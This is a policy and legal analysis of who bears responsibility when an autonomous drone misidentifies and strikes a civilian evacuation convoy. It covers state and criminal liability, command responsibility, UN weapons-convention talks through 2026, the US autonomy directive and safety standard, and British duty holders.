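The case would be much harder if the test report had been favourable, the road had been clear of known civilians, and the software had failed unexpectedly. Bo and colleagues report that the United States does not regard unintended harm from an accident or malfunction as a violation in itself. Switzerland argues that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, including when a weapon malfunctions. The American view fits existing law better for a true accident, such as a bomb that falls on a house because a fin broke. It is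 less convincing for machine learning, because an army that knows its software will sometimes misidentify vehicles can hardly call each error unexpected. Much depends on how much care the law requires. One suggested test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, but lawyers still disagree about it.

The state may also have broken the law long before the launch. States must train their forces in humanitarian law and give commanders access to legal advisers. Parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Bo and colleagues note that these duties have no clear measures of failure, so it would be hard to prove that a review was too superficial. Still, the duties extend responsibility to the people who chose, tested and approved the drone, which makes it less important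 to find the one person whose mistake killed the evacuees.

A responsible state must stop a continuing violation, give assurances against repetition if circumstances require them, and make full reparation. The government experts who discuss autonomous weapons at the UN confirmed in 2022 that this responsibility covers such weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. But the claim normally belongs to another state, and courts often can't hear one from the evacuees' families.

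### The captain who launched it

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited act. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The captain would be guilty if she had programmed the drone to attack the relief agency's lorries, but she was trying to hit the enemy's.

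She did, however, know that the drone often made this mistake. That may be enough if recklessness, the conscious acceptance of an unjustified risk, can replace intent. The Rome Statute generally requires a person to mean to cause a result or to know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted this as near certainty, which excludes most recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less strict. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, it held that a reckless attack on civilians could be "wilful" and therefore criminal.

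If the captain had read the relief agency's message and launched the drone anyway, a court that followed the *Galić* judgment might convict her, while the International Criminal Court probably would not. In fact, she didn't know about the evacuation, so the prosecution would be weaker in either court. She was careless in not checking, but carelessness alone isn't enough for these crimes. Her own country might be able to prosecute her for manslaughter or neglect of duty.

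Bo and colleagues identify two further obstacles. There is no agreed international definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself. So an international court can't convict the captain of breaking the rule that the state most clearly broke. This would also be true if she had carelessly shelled the road, but it matters more with autonomous weapons because the people who use them will more often cause deaths they didn't specifically intend.

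The engineers who developed the drone's detector are even further from criminal liability. They might be guilty if they knowingly helped somebody plan attacks on civilians, but writing poor software is not enough. Many people set the parameters of an autonomous weapon between design and launch, and it is unclear when their contributions would amount to taking part in a crime.

Keeping a person in the decision doesn't necessarily make it easier to convict anyone. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, describe a pilot who attacks a convoy because uncrewed sensor drones have assessed it as a legitimate target. An investigation finds that the drones misinterpreted their data and that the convoy was full of refugees. A pilot who honestly believed the drones' assessment would lack the intent for a war crime, and the drones can't have intent. The drones also wouldn't count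 as autonomous weapons on most definitions, because the pilot decided to attack.

Walker-Munro and Assaad argue that liability in human-machine teams should depend on how the person and the machine interacted. Information passes in both directions, so each can affect what the other perceives and does, and it may be difficult to tell which of them made a particular decision. If a pilot was working with drones, for example, a court would want to know whether he saw the raw images or only a label, how often the drones had been wrong before, and whether he had time to look again. This approach is fairer than assuming that whoever pressed the button was in control, but it makes it hard for the pilot to know in advance what the law expects of him.

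### The colonel who commanded her

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for a subordinate's crime that the superior failed to prevent or punish. For a military commander, the Rome Statute has four main requirements:

- the commander had effective control over the forces;
- those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
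- the commander knew about the crime or should have known;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation.

The "should have known" standard can cover a colonel who missed warnings that a more careful officer would have noticed, but only if somebody under his command committed a crime. If the captain's carelessness wasn't criminal, the colonel had no crime to prevent or punish. The drone can't count as the subordinate who committed the crime, because it can't form an intent and so can't commit a war crime.

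Some lawyers have suggested treating the machine as a subordinate. This would make a colonel who negligently deployed it liable, but it would stretch the doctrine of command responsibility a long way, because he would be convicted of failing to control a subordinate's crime when no subordinate had committed one. It would be simpler to ask what crime he committed through his own decisions. If he ordered the mission, he could be liable for that order, but the prosecutor would have the same difficulty proving intent as with the captain.

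The doctrine applies as usual when a person misuses the machine. Suppose the captain had deliberately widened the target profile to include buses, two earlier missions had killed villagers, and the colonel had read the reports but left her in charge. The weapon's autonomy wouldn't matter, because she would have committed a crime and he would have known about it. Even then, convicting a commander is not easy. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority found serious errors in the trial judges' conclusion that he had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

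Repeated accidents would also weaken the colonel's case. After the first strike, he could say that he hadn't expected the drone to hit civilians. After a fifth involving the same software and the same sort of road, a prosecutor could argue that he knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A requirement to report every such strike to him could therefore matter as much as the legal definition of command responsibility.

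### What governments have agreed

Most of the international guidance comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Governments add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 and have done so through a Group of Governmental Experts since 2017.

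In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, none of which is legally binding. One requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This applies throughout the weapon's life, including design, testing and launch. Another requires states to ensure accountability under international law, including by operating the weapon within a responsible chain of human command. The principles rule out holding the machine responsible, but they don't settle whether responsibility falls on a junior or senior commander, the engineers or the state.

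The experts later drafted more detailed provisions on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025). The draft's section on accountability would oblige states to ensure individual accountability, suppress violations, and have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents. States "should" also provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. The weaker verb matters because the interface and training determine whether a captain can understand what she is launching. A screen that displayed the test report's warning before every launch would protect civilians and make it much harder for her to deny knowing the risk.

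The group adopted a revised version by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a difficult final week. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from later that month, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. France welcomed the provisions on accountability but listed how to put them into practice among the subjects that still needed work.

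The adopted text covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out have chosen the specific target and the timing. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the group's last day that a particular enemy formation could count as a specific target, but a class of targets from which the machine chooses could not. The text therefore covers the captain's drone, but would not if she had sent it after one identified convoy at a chosen time.

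Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations. It added that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. Other governments may not share that reading, but the text isn't binding, so nobody can use it to settle the disagreement in court.

Governments have also made commitments outside the convention. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though Russia and China have not. Endorsing states commit to legal reviews, training, safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system, and having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. Senior oversight is a useful addition because it covers decisions made well above the captain. However, the declaration isn't binding and has no complaints procedure.

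The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call for responsible use. A similar number endorsed a more specific "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. The blueprint repeats that responsibility can't pass to machines. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them. The summits have helped officials discuss military AI more broadly than the weapons convention allows, but they are a weak basis for common rules without the support of the two leading AI powers.

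### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments want the rules to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it generally means that people must understand a weapon well enough, and limit and direct its use closely enough, for its attacks to reflect human decisions.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is persuasive for blame, which depends on control and foresight. It is less true of state responsibility, because a state can owe reparation even when no individual had enough control to deserve punishment.

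The experts' December draft instead used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area and duration of the mission, and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should disable itself. The captain limited the area and duration, but the draft doesn't specify whether six hours was too long. Requiring a human check after one attack would still have allowed the drone to kill the evacuees, but it would have protected the next lorry.

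Governments still disagree about how much these words require. Türkiye stated that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Russia considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. This flexibility is partly justified, because a ship's defences against missiles need different supervision from a drone over a road that civilians use. But if each army defines the standard for itself, a foreign investigator has little basis for judging the captain. An army could also claim to meet the standard by naming a captain as the controller of a weapon she doesn't understand, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

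### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, endorsed the experts' text and gave them two more years to develop it into an instrument. The conference did not decide whether the instrument will be binding, but the experts must recommend its legal status in a report to the parties in 2028. The new mandate is a modest advance, because the experts previously had only to agree on elements for an instrument.

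日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, compared the mandates on offer.

| Mandate | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' meeting in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
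| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' meeting in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided status | Report to the parties' meeting in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about speed is reasonable, but governments can easily ignore a non-binding document, and the proposed 2029 deadline further reduced the advantage of speed.

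Russia took a similar position for different reasons. It told the preparatory committee in September that humanitarian law already applies fully, that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful. At the conference, Russia also raised procedural objections, according to the legal news service Jurist. The parties failed to agree even on an agenda or rules of procedure.

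In September China supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but gave few reasons. In a 2022 working paper, it had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined so narrowly that a weapon people could switch off would not qualify. China could therefore support a ban in principle without giving up much that an army would want to use. In October 2026 it abstained when a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

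Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the one-year mandate for a protocol. They argued that governments should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating instead of repeating the same discussions. Austria had warned in September that technology was advancing quickly and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general. Seventy-six were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text as it stood before the last-minute changes. Seventy of those were parties to the convention, a majority of its parties, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block the start of negotiations.

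The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted treaty negotiations in 2027. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the draft. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because they might attack civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, and because police or criminals might acquire them. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can temporarily become a lawful target, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it.

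These are strong reasons, yet neither addition would have saved the evacuees. The captain's drone was searching for vehicles, and military lorries are military by nature. She would have needed a rule against using a weapon that often mistakes one lorry for another. The ICRC also supports strict requirements on predictability and reliability. 日本時事新聞 reported that it regretted that a ban on unpredictable weapons was dropped from the experts' final text despite wide support.

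A protocol that the United States, Russia and China refused to join would not bind them. This is the best argument for continuing to work by consensus, but consensus also lets the states with the most advanced weapons delay everyone else. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the consensus process, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, and hope that it would influence governments that stayed out.

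### Is the gap in the law?

The law of state responsibility is mostly adequate. It attributes the captain's conduct to her state, requires no proof of murderous intent, and provides for reparation. It lacks an agreed standard of care for software that makes mistakes, but governments could supply one without a treaty. Bo and colleagues recommend that states specify who must do what at each stage of a weapon's development and use, and what knowledge and care the law requires of each person. If states had agreed that an officer must check for evacuations immediately before launch, a breach would be much easier to distinguish from an accident.

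Criminal law has a gap, because a person can kill civilians through serious carelessness without committing a war crime. States could close part of it by agreeing that recklessness is enough for a war crime. A new protocol wouldn't necessarily do this. The convention's 1996 protocol on mines requires states to punish people who break its rules and wilfully kill civilians, and similar wording for autonomous weapons would revive the argument about what "wilfully" means. Soldiers in combat also have to decide quickly and with poor information, which is a good reason not to criminalise every mistake. If the captain was merely negligent, compensation from her state and disciplinary action by her army may be more suitable than a trial for war crimes.

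The families would face practical difficulties even with better law. The army that launched the drone would hold the evidence that the captain had read the test report and that the relief agency's message had reached headquarters. Another government would have to decide that a claim was worth the strain on diplomatic relations. The United States, Russia and China are not members of the International Criminal Court. The court can still try their soldiers for crimes on a member's territory, but it has no police force to arrest them, so in most cases the state that sent the captain would decide whether to prosecute her.

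## How do armed forces assign responsibility internally?

If the captain's own state decides what happens to her, its internal military rules may matter more to her than the Rome Statute does. Those rules assign people duties at each stage of a weapon's life, mostly by rank or post, rather than starting from a crime. Long before the launch, somebody had to test the drone, accept the remaining risk and certify the captain as fit to operate it.

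### The American directive on autonomous weapons

If the captain serves in the US Army, her drone falls under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest public version of a policy from 2012. The directive, much like the UN experts' text, treats a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without an operator's intervention.

The Secretary of the Army, a civilian, is responsible for the design. The Army must arrange a legal review, certify that the drone's operators have had suitable training, and test the drone realistically, including against enemies who try to fool it. Officials outside the Army oversee the standards for those tests, so the Army doesn't decide alone how to test a weapon it wants.

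Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve the weapon. Before units receive it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. If the Army later changes the algorithms, targets or setting so much that the weapon falls outside the original approval, the weapon must go through both reviews again. The Deputy Secretary can waive either review for urgent military need, as Breaking Defense noted when the 2023 version appeared.

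Some weapons don't need a senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The second and third exceptions cover only weapons that attack objects. The captain's drone hunts for lorries along a road and fits none of the four exceptions, so it needs both reviews. The Army could avoid these reviews by calling the drone semi-autonomous and having an operator choose each target, provided the drone had no autonomous mode. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy.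 Their software could do more than the rules allow, so a rule change alone could make them autonomous.

Once units have the drone, the combatant commander (the senior officer in charge of American forces in a region) must ensure that they use it only in ways consistent with its testing and approval. Everyone who authorises, directs or carries out an attack, including the captain and the colonel, must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

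It is hard to know how strict the reviews are or whether they have stopped any bad ideas. According to Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review as of 2019. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) said the department had disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

### How much human judgement is appropriate?

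The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It spells out part of what this involves. The controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, and provide clear ways to turn functions on and off. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more instructions.

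The directive does not require a person to approve each target. The United States told the UN experts' group in 2018 that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise it when they decide where and when to use a weapon. The captain made such a decision when she chose the road and the six-hour limit. The directive provides no way to tell whether that was enough judgement for a drone known to have trouble with civilian lorries.

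Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. Deveraux (2026) writes in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, that the directive describes in detail how to get approval to develop an autonomous weapon but offers little guidance on using one. He thinks the debate has focused too much on the last seconds of a strike. In his view, people are always in control of these weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them.

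He proposes rules of four kinds:

| Subject | What the rules would require | Effect on the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Special training for those who plan or launch attacks with these weapons | She and the planning staff would need a recognised qualification |
| Authority | A proper planning process before launch, without keeping the decision at an unnecessarily high rank | The colonel could approve the mission on the advice of a certified staff |
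| Restrictions | Limits on targets and situations, and a checklist for each mission | The staff would have to consider the civilians expected on the road |
| Accountability | Set procedures for reporting and investigating unintended attacks | The Army would have to investigate the strike and share the lessons |

The checklist is the most useful of these for the evacuees, because brigade headquarters already had the relief agency's message and its staff needed a reason to look for it. The proposal on authority is riskier. Deveraux argues that a lawful planning process by certified staff amounts to appropriate judgement, as it does for other destructive munitions. But an artillery shell lands roughly where the staff decided, while the drone selects its target hours later, when the plan may be out of date.

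This vagueness, like the flexible wording in the UN draft, is defensible because different weapons need different supervision. But the Army could still write rules for each type of weapon. Without them, the captain can't know in advance what her superiors will consider appropriate, and they can decide after an attack that her judgement fell short.

### An overdue rewrite

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to who is responsible.

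The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" in a clause about obligations on matters such as free speech, unlawful surveillance and privacy. The clause doesn't specify who is responsible if a drone hits the wrong lorry.

People disagree about what the rewrite should do. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defence secretary that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the United States experiment with autonomy faster, but also that the directive cover more systems. It argues that software which chooses targets and assigns drones to them should count as an autonomous weapon in its own right.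 This would close a loophole, since the person who launches a simple drone may have less influence over who dies than the software that assigned its target.

Congress may write its own rule. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports on a provision that would keep authority over lethal force with humans. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite or waive by itself.

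The department is also changing who holds these jobs. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, issued under the department's newer name, puts one manager in charge of developing, buying and fielding many uncrewed systems and their autonomy software. The Deputy Secretary supervises this manager, who is under pressure to deliver the drones, and can also waive the senior reviews that serve as a safeguard.

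The Pentagon also wants an Autonomous Warfare Command with some of the powers of a military service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials aim to have it working by October 2027, though they need legislation to create a new unified command. If it gets those powers, one headquarters could both certify drone operators and send them into combat. That would make it easier to identify who was responsible, but it would weaken the current separation between the service that prepares the weapon and the commander who wants to use it.

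### From a hazard to a signature

Under the directive, designers are to follow MIL-STD-882E, a Defense Department safety standard from 2012. The standard sets a risk level based on the severity and probability of a possible accident, and that level determines who must accept the risk that remains after all planned safety measures.

A catastrophic accident is one that could kill or permanently disable somebody, cause severe and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. The other three categories are critical, marginal and negligible. The numerical ranges below are the examples in the standard's appendix and apply to the whole service life of one item.

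| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

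Under the department's engineering rules, only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of projects, can accept a serious one. Reforms announced in November 2025 are replacing these officers with "portfolio acquisition executives". The project's manager can accept a medium or low risk. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

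Suppose the hazard is that the captain's drone attacks a civilian lorry. This fits the standard's definition of a mishap, which includes any event that causes unintentional death, although some engineers would call it a targeting error and not an accident. The severity is catastrophic. Trials suggest that 3 in every 100 drones would make this mistake during their service lives, which makes it "probable". The risk is therefore high, and the Army's acquisition chief must decide whether to accept it.

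The manufacturer then adds a second sensor, and the estimate drops to 1 in 2,000. That counts as "remote", so the risk is now rated "serious" and a less senior official can sign off on it.

This sensibly sends the worst risks to the most senior people, but the categories are very broad. If the Army buys 4,000 drones, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of such an attack, it should expect about two attacks. If the chance were 1 in 500,000, it should expect almost none, yet the same official would accept both risks as "serious". The "catastrophic" category also covers both killing one person and killing 11. A project can get approval for a more precise table, and for a large fleet it probably should.

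The estimate may be weak. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, testers would need about 6,000 simulated service lives without a mistake. They would need about three million to rate the risk as medium. Even then, the result would apply only to roads that resemble the ones in the simulation.

Because nobody can reliably calculate how often a piece of software will fail, the standard also classifies software by how much control it has:

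1. **Autonomous:** it controls dangerous equipment, and nothing else can detect and stop a mistake in time.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** an independent safeguard has time to step in, or the software displays a warning on which a person must act immediately.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** something else must complete its commands, and there are several independent safeguards.
4. **Influential:** it informs a person's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident.
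5. **No safety impact.**

The drone's software is in the first category because nobody can stop the drone once it has chosen a lorry. The drone could kill someone, so the standard demands the most rigorous work: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and thorough safety testing. If the project leaves any of this out, its manager must either pay for the missing work or seek acceptance of a high risk. The decision to accept that risk would go back to the Army's acquisition chief, regardless of the 1-in-2,000 estimate.

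Giving the captain an abort button might move the software into the second category, but the standard would still require the same work, because a mistake could kill someone. This is a good rule because it stops a manufacturer from using a hurried human as an excuse for less careful software. The requirement to analyse code is less useful now, since reading a neural network's code reveals little about which lorries it will misidentify.

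### Britain's duty holders

In Britain, the person responsible for the risk is more likely to command the people who use the equipment. This arrangement resulted from an accident unrelated to autonomy. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, an RAF patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died.

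Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that a proper safety case would have revealed the danger. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case with advice from the defence company QinetiQ, and a Ministry of Defence team had accepted it. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave criticised all three organisations and named individuals in each. He also found that years of reorganisation and cost-cutting had spread responsibility for airworthiness too thinly.

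The ministry then set up the Military Aviation Authority and a system of duty holders. A duty holder is a named person who is personally responsible for the safety of an activity that could kill people. Military aviation has three levels of duty holder. The delivery duty holder often commands an air station, the operating duty holder is usually a much more senior officer, and the senior duty holder is normally the head of the service. Each must keep the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A station commander who can't do that must refer the risk upwards or stop the flying. The ministry now also uses duty holders for other dangerous activities.

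Naming a responsible person has practical effect because that person can stop the activity. The American official who accepts a risk normally works in the organisation that buys the weapon and may never meet its operators, although the users' representative gives the operators some influence. A British duty holder is closer to the activity, but may also be under pressure to continue it.

Duty holders mainly protect the forces' own people and members of the public endangered by the forces' activities. If the drone crashed into a barracks during training, the duty holder would have to answer questions about it. But whether the captain should have attacked that lorry in a war is mostly a matter for the chain of command, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

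Under Def Stan 00-056, the ministry's standard for safety management, suppliers must identify hazards, reduce the risks and provide evidence for the safety case. A companion standard, Def Stan 00-055, covers software. The duty holder uses the supplier's evidence but still makes the decision. The Nimrod case shows what can happen when the customer doesn't read that evidence critically.

In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It requires the main organisations within British defence to each appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how the organisation applies the ministry's AI principles, including clear human responsibility. The directive covers AI from planning to disposal, so this officer should be asking about the drone's training pictures years before a captain sees the drone. The drone then has a project leader, an AI officer, a duty holder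 and an operational commander. Each role is sensible, but it needs to be clear whose decision counts when the AI officer objects and the others want to go ahead.

### NATO, Australia, Russia and India

NATO's rules are much less specific. Its 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, includes a principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability", but doesn't specify which human is responsible. This is understandable because NATO's members have their own armies and laws, but the principle would not help much in assigning responsibility if a Dutch officer sent a German drone after a target that American software had picked.

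Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021, after a workshop with more than 100 participants. The report isn't official policy, but it gives project teams practical tools. It has teams consider who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, whether they can trust it, whether its use is lawful and how it records its actions. For each ethical risk, a team writes down what it will do, by when and who is responsible. For larger projects, the report proposes that the contractor produce a legal and ethical assurance plan. If the drone's developers had used this method, they would have made a named person responsible for addressing the confusion between lorries by a set date, though this wouldn't have guaranteed a solution.

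Russia, in its submission to the UN experts, holds that responsibility rests with the official who gives an autonomous weapon its task and orders its use, and that this person must know how the weapon works. This rule is clear and would fit the captain or the colonel, but it tends to place too little responsibility on the people who built and approved the drone. In October 2024, India's defence ministry launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces. It concentrates on qualities of the system, such as reliability, safety and transparency, so it is more useful for judging a product than for deciding which officer must answer for an attack.

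### Who signs for the drone?

The captain's drone would pass through roughly these hands in the American and British systems:

| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Start of development | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman approve it | The project's leaders approve it, with oversight from the Responsible AI Senior Officer |
| Delivery by the supplier | The company signs off the hazard analyses and test results in its contract | The company signs off the safety evidence in its contract |
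| Legal review | Military lawyers, with the department's General Counsel involved in the senior review | Lawyers in the Ministry of Defence |
| Residual risk | The acquisition chief, program executive or project manager, depending on the level | The duty holder, for risks to the forces and the public |
| Issue to units | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman approve it again | The service accepts it on the basis of the safety case and other approvals |
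| Operator training | The Army certifies the captain | Her commanders confirm that she is competent |
| The mission | The colonel approves it | The colonel approves it |
| The launch | The captain | The captain |

Nearly all the special signatures come before the mission. The officials in the early rows knew about the drone's weakness but couldn't have known about the evacuation. The captain and the colonel could have known about both, yet the American directive requires them only to use appropriate care and judgement. If the launch screen displayed the test report's warning, the army could require the captain to record how she responded.

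### Does accepting a risk mean answering for the harm?

The official who accepted the 1-in-2,000 risk did so on behalf of the government. If a drone then kills 11 people, that official can fairly be asked to justify the decision, and might answer that the alternative was a bomb that would have killed more civilians. The official's signature doesn't make them guilty of anything or oblige them to pay the victims' families, and it isn't evidence of a crime that a commander failed to prevent. It may help the supplier, which can sometimes defend itself by showing that the government approved the design.

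Armed forces decide separately whether to punish anybody. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none of them with a crime. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An investigation found serious errors but no violation of the law, and the Department of Defense disciplined nobody. People chose the target in both cases, so autonomy can't explain the lenient outcomes.

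British duty holders are formally personally responsible, and individuals can be prosecuted, but the Ministry of Defence can't be prosecuted under the Health and Safety at Work Act. After three reservists died on a special forces selection march in Wales in 2013, the safety regulator could only formally censure the ministry. A court martial later acquitted two soldiers who had helped run the march.

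Officers also change posts every few years, so the person who signed to accept the risk may have retired before the drone is used in a war. The duty holder system handles this better because a new commander takes over responsibility for the continuing risk and can't simply rely on a predecessor's signature.

Reporting requirements can also push officials towards one decision. In November 2026 the American defence secretary told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The requirement is partly fair, because refusing protection can also kill people. But if officials must explain every refusal and can approve requests without comment, they will learn to approve them.

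MIL-STD-882E offers a better mechanism by requiring someone to formally accept the new, higher risk if a known hazard proves more dangerous than first estimated. After the second or third mistaken strike on a lorry, the responsible official would have to review the 1-in-2,000 figure and either accept a higher risk or withdraw the drone. This works only if the captain's unit reports each mistaken strike to the office that manages the drone, so Deveraux suggests a shared database of mishaps like the one for military aviation.

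## Why do civil and military rules differ, and which apply to a product used for both?

The lorry driver at the port, the motorcyclist and the warehouse packer could seek compensation from a company or an insurer, while the evacuees' families would depend mostly on the goodwill of the state that killed their relatives. The port tractor and the drone had similar faults, since the software in both misidentified what it detected, so the difference in what the victims can expect comes mostly from the rules.

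| Question | Civil systems | Military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the rules name? | Usually a company, sometimes with a licensed professional such as a ship's master | Officials and officers, by post or rank |
| Who accepts the residual risk? | The company, within limits that a regulator sets | An acquisition official in the United States, a duty holder in Britain |
| What counts as wrongful harm? | Almost any injury, though some claims also require fault | A breach of the law of war, or an accident that hurts the forces' own people or the public |
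| Who may sue? | The injured person, or an insurer that has paid them | Often nobody after combat, though some people can after accidents at home |
| Who investigates? | Police, regulators and independent accident investigators | Mostly the armed forces themselves |
| What does the public see? | Approvals, many accident reports and court judgments | General policies and some summaries, but few test results |

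Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for a public register of authorised vehicles and inspectors to investigate incidents, but the American defence department publishes no comparable list of the autonomous weapons it has approved.

### Why armed forces have separate rules

A civil regulator can treat an injury as a sign that something went wrong. Armed forces buy weapons to injure people, and the law of war allows them to kill enemy fighters and to cause some civilian deaths they foresee. An enemy soldier's family can't argue that a drone was defective just because it killed him. This is a good reason to have separate rules for attacks, but not for an army truck that runs over a pedestrian near its barracks, since nobody meant to hurt her.

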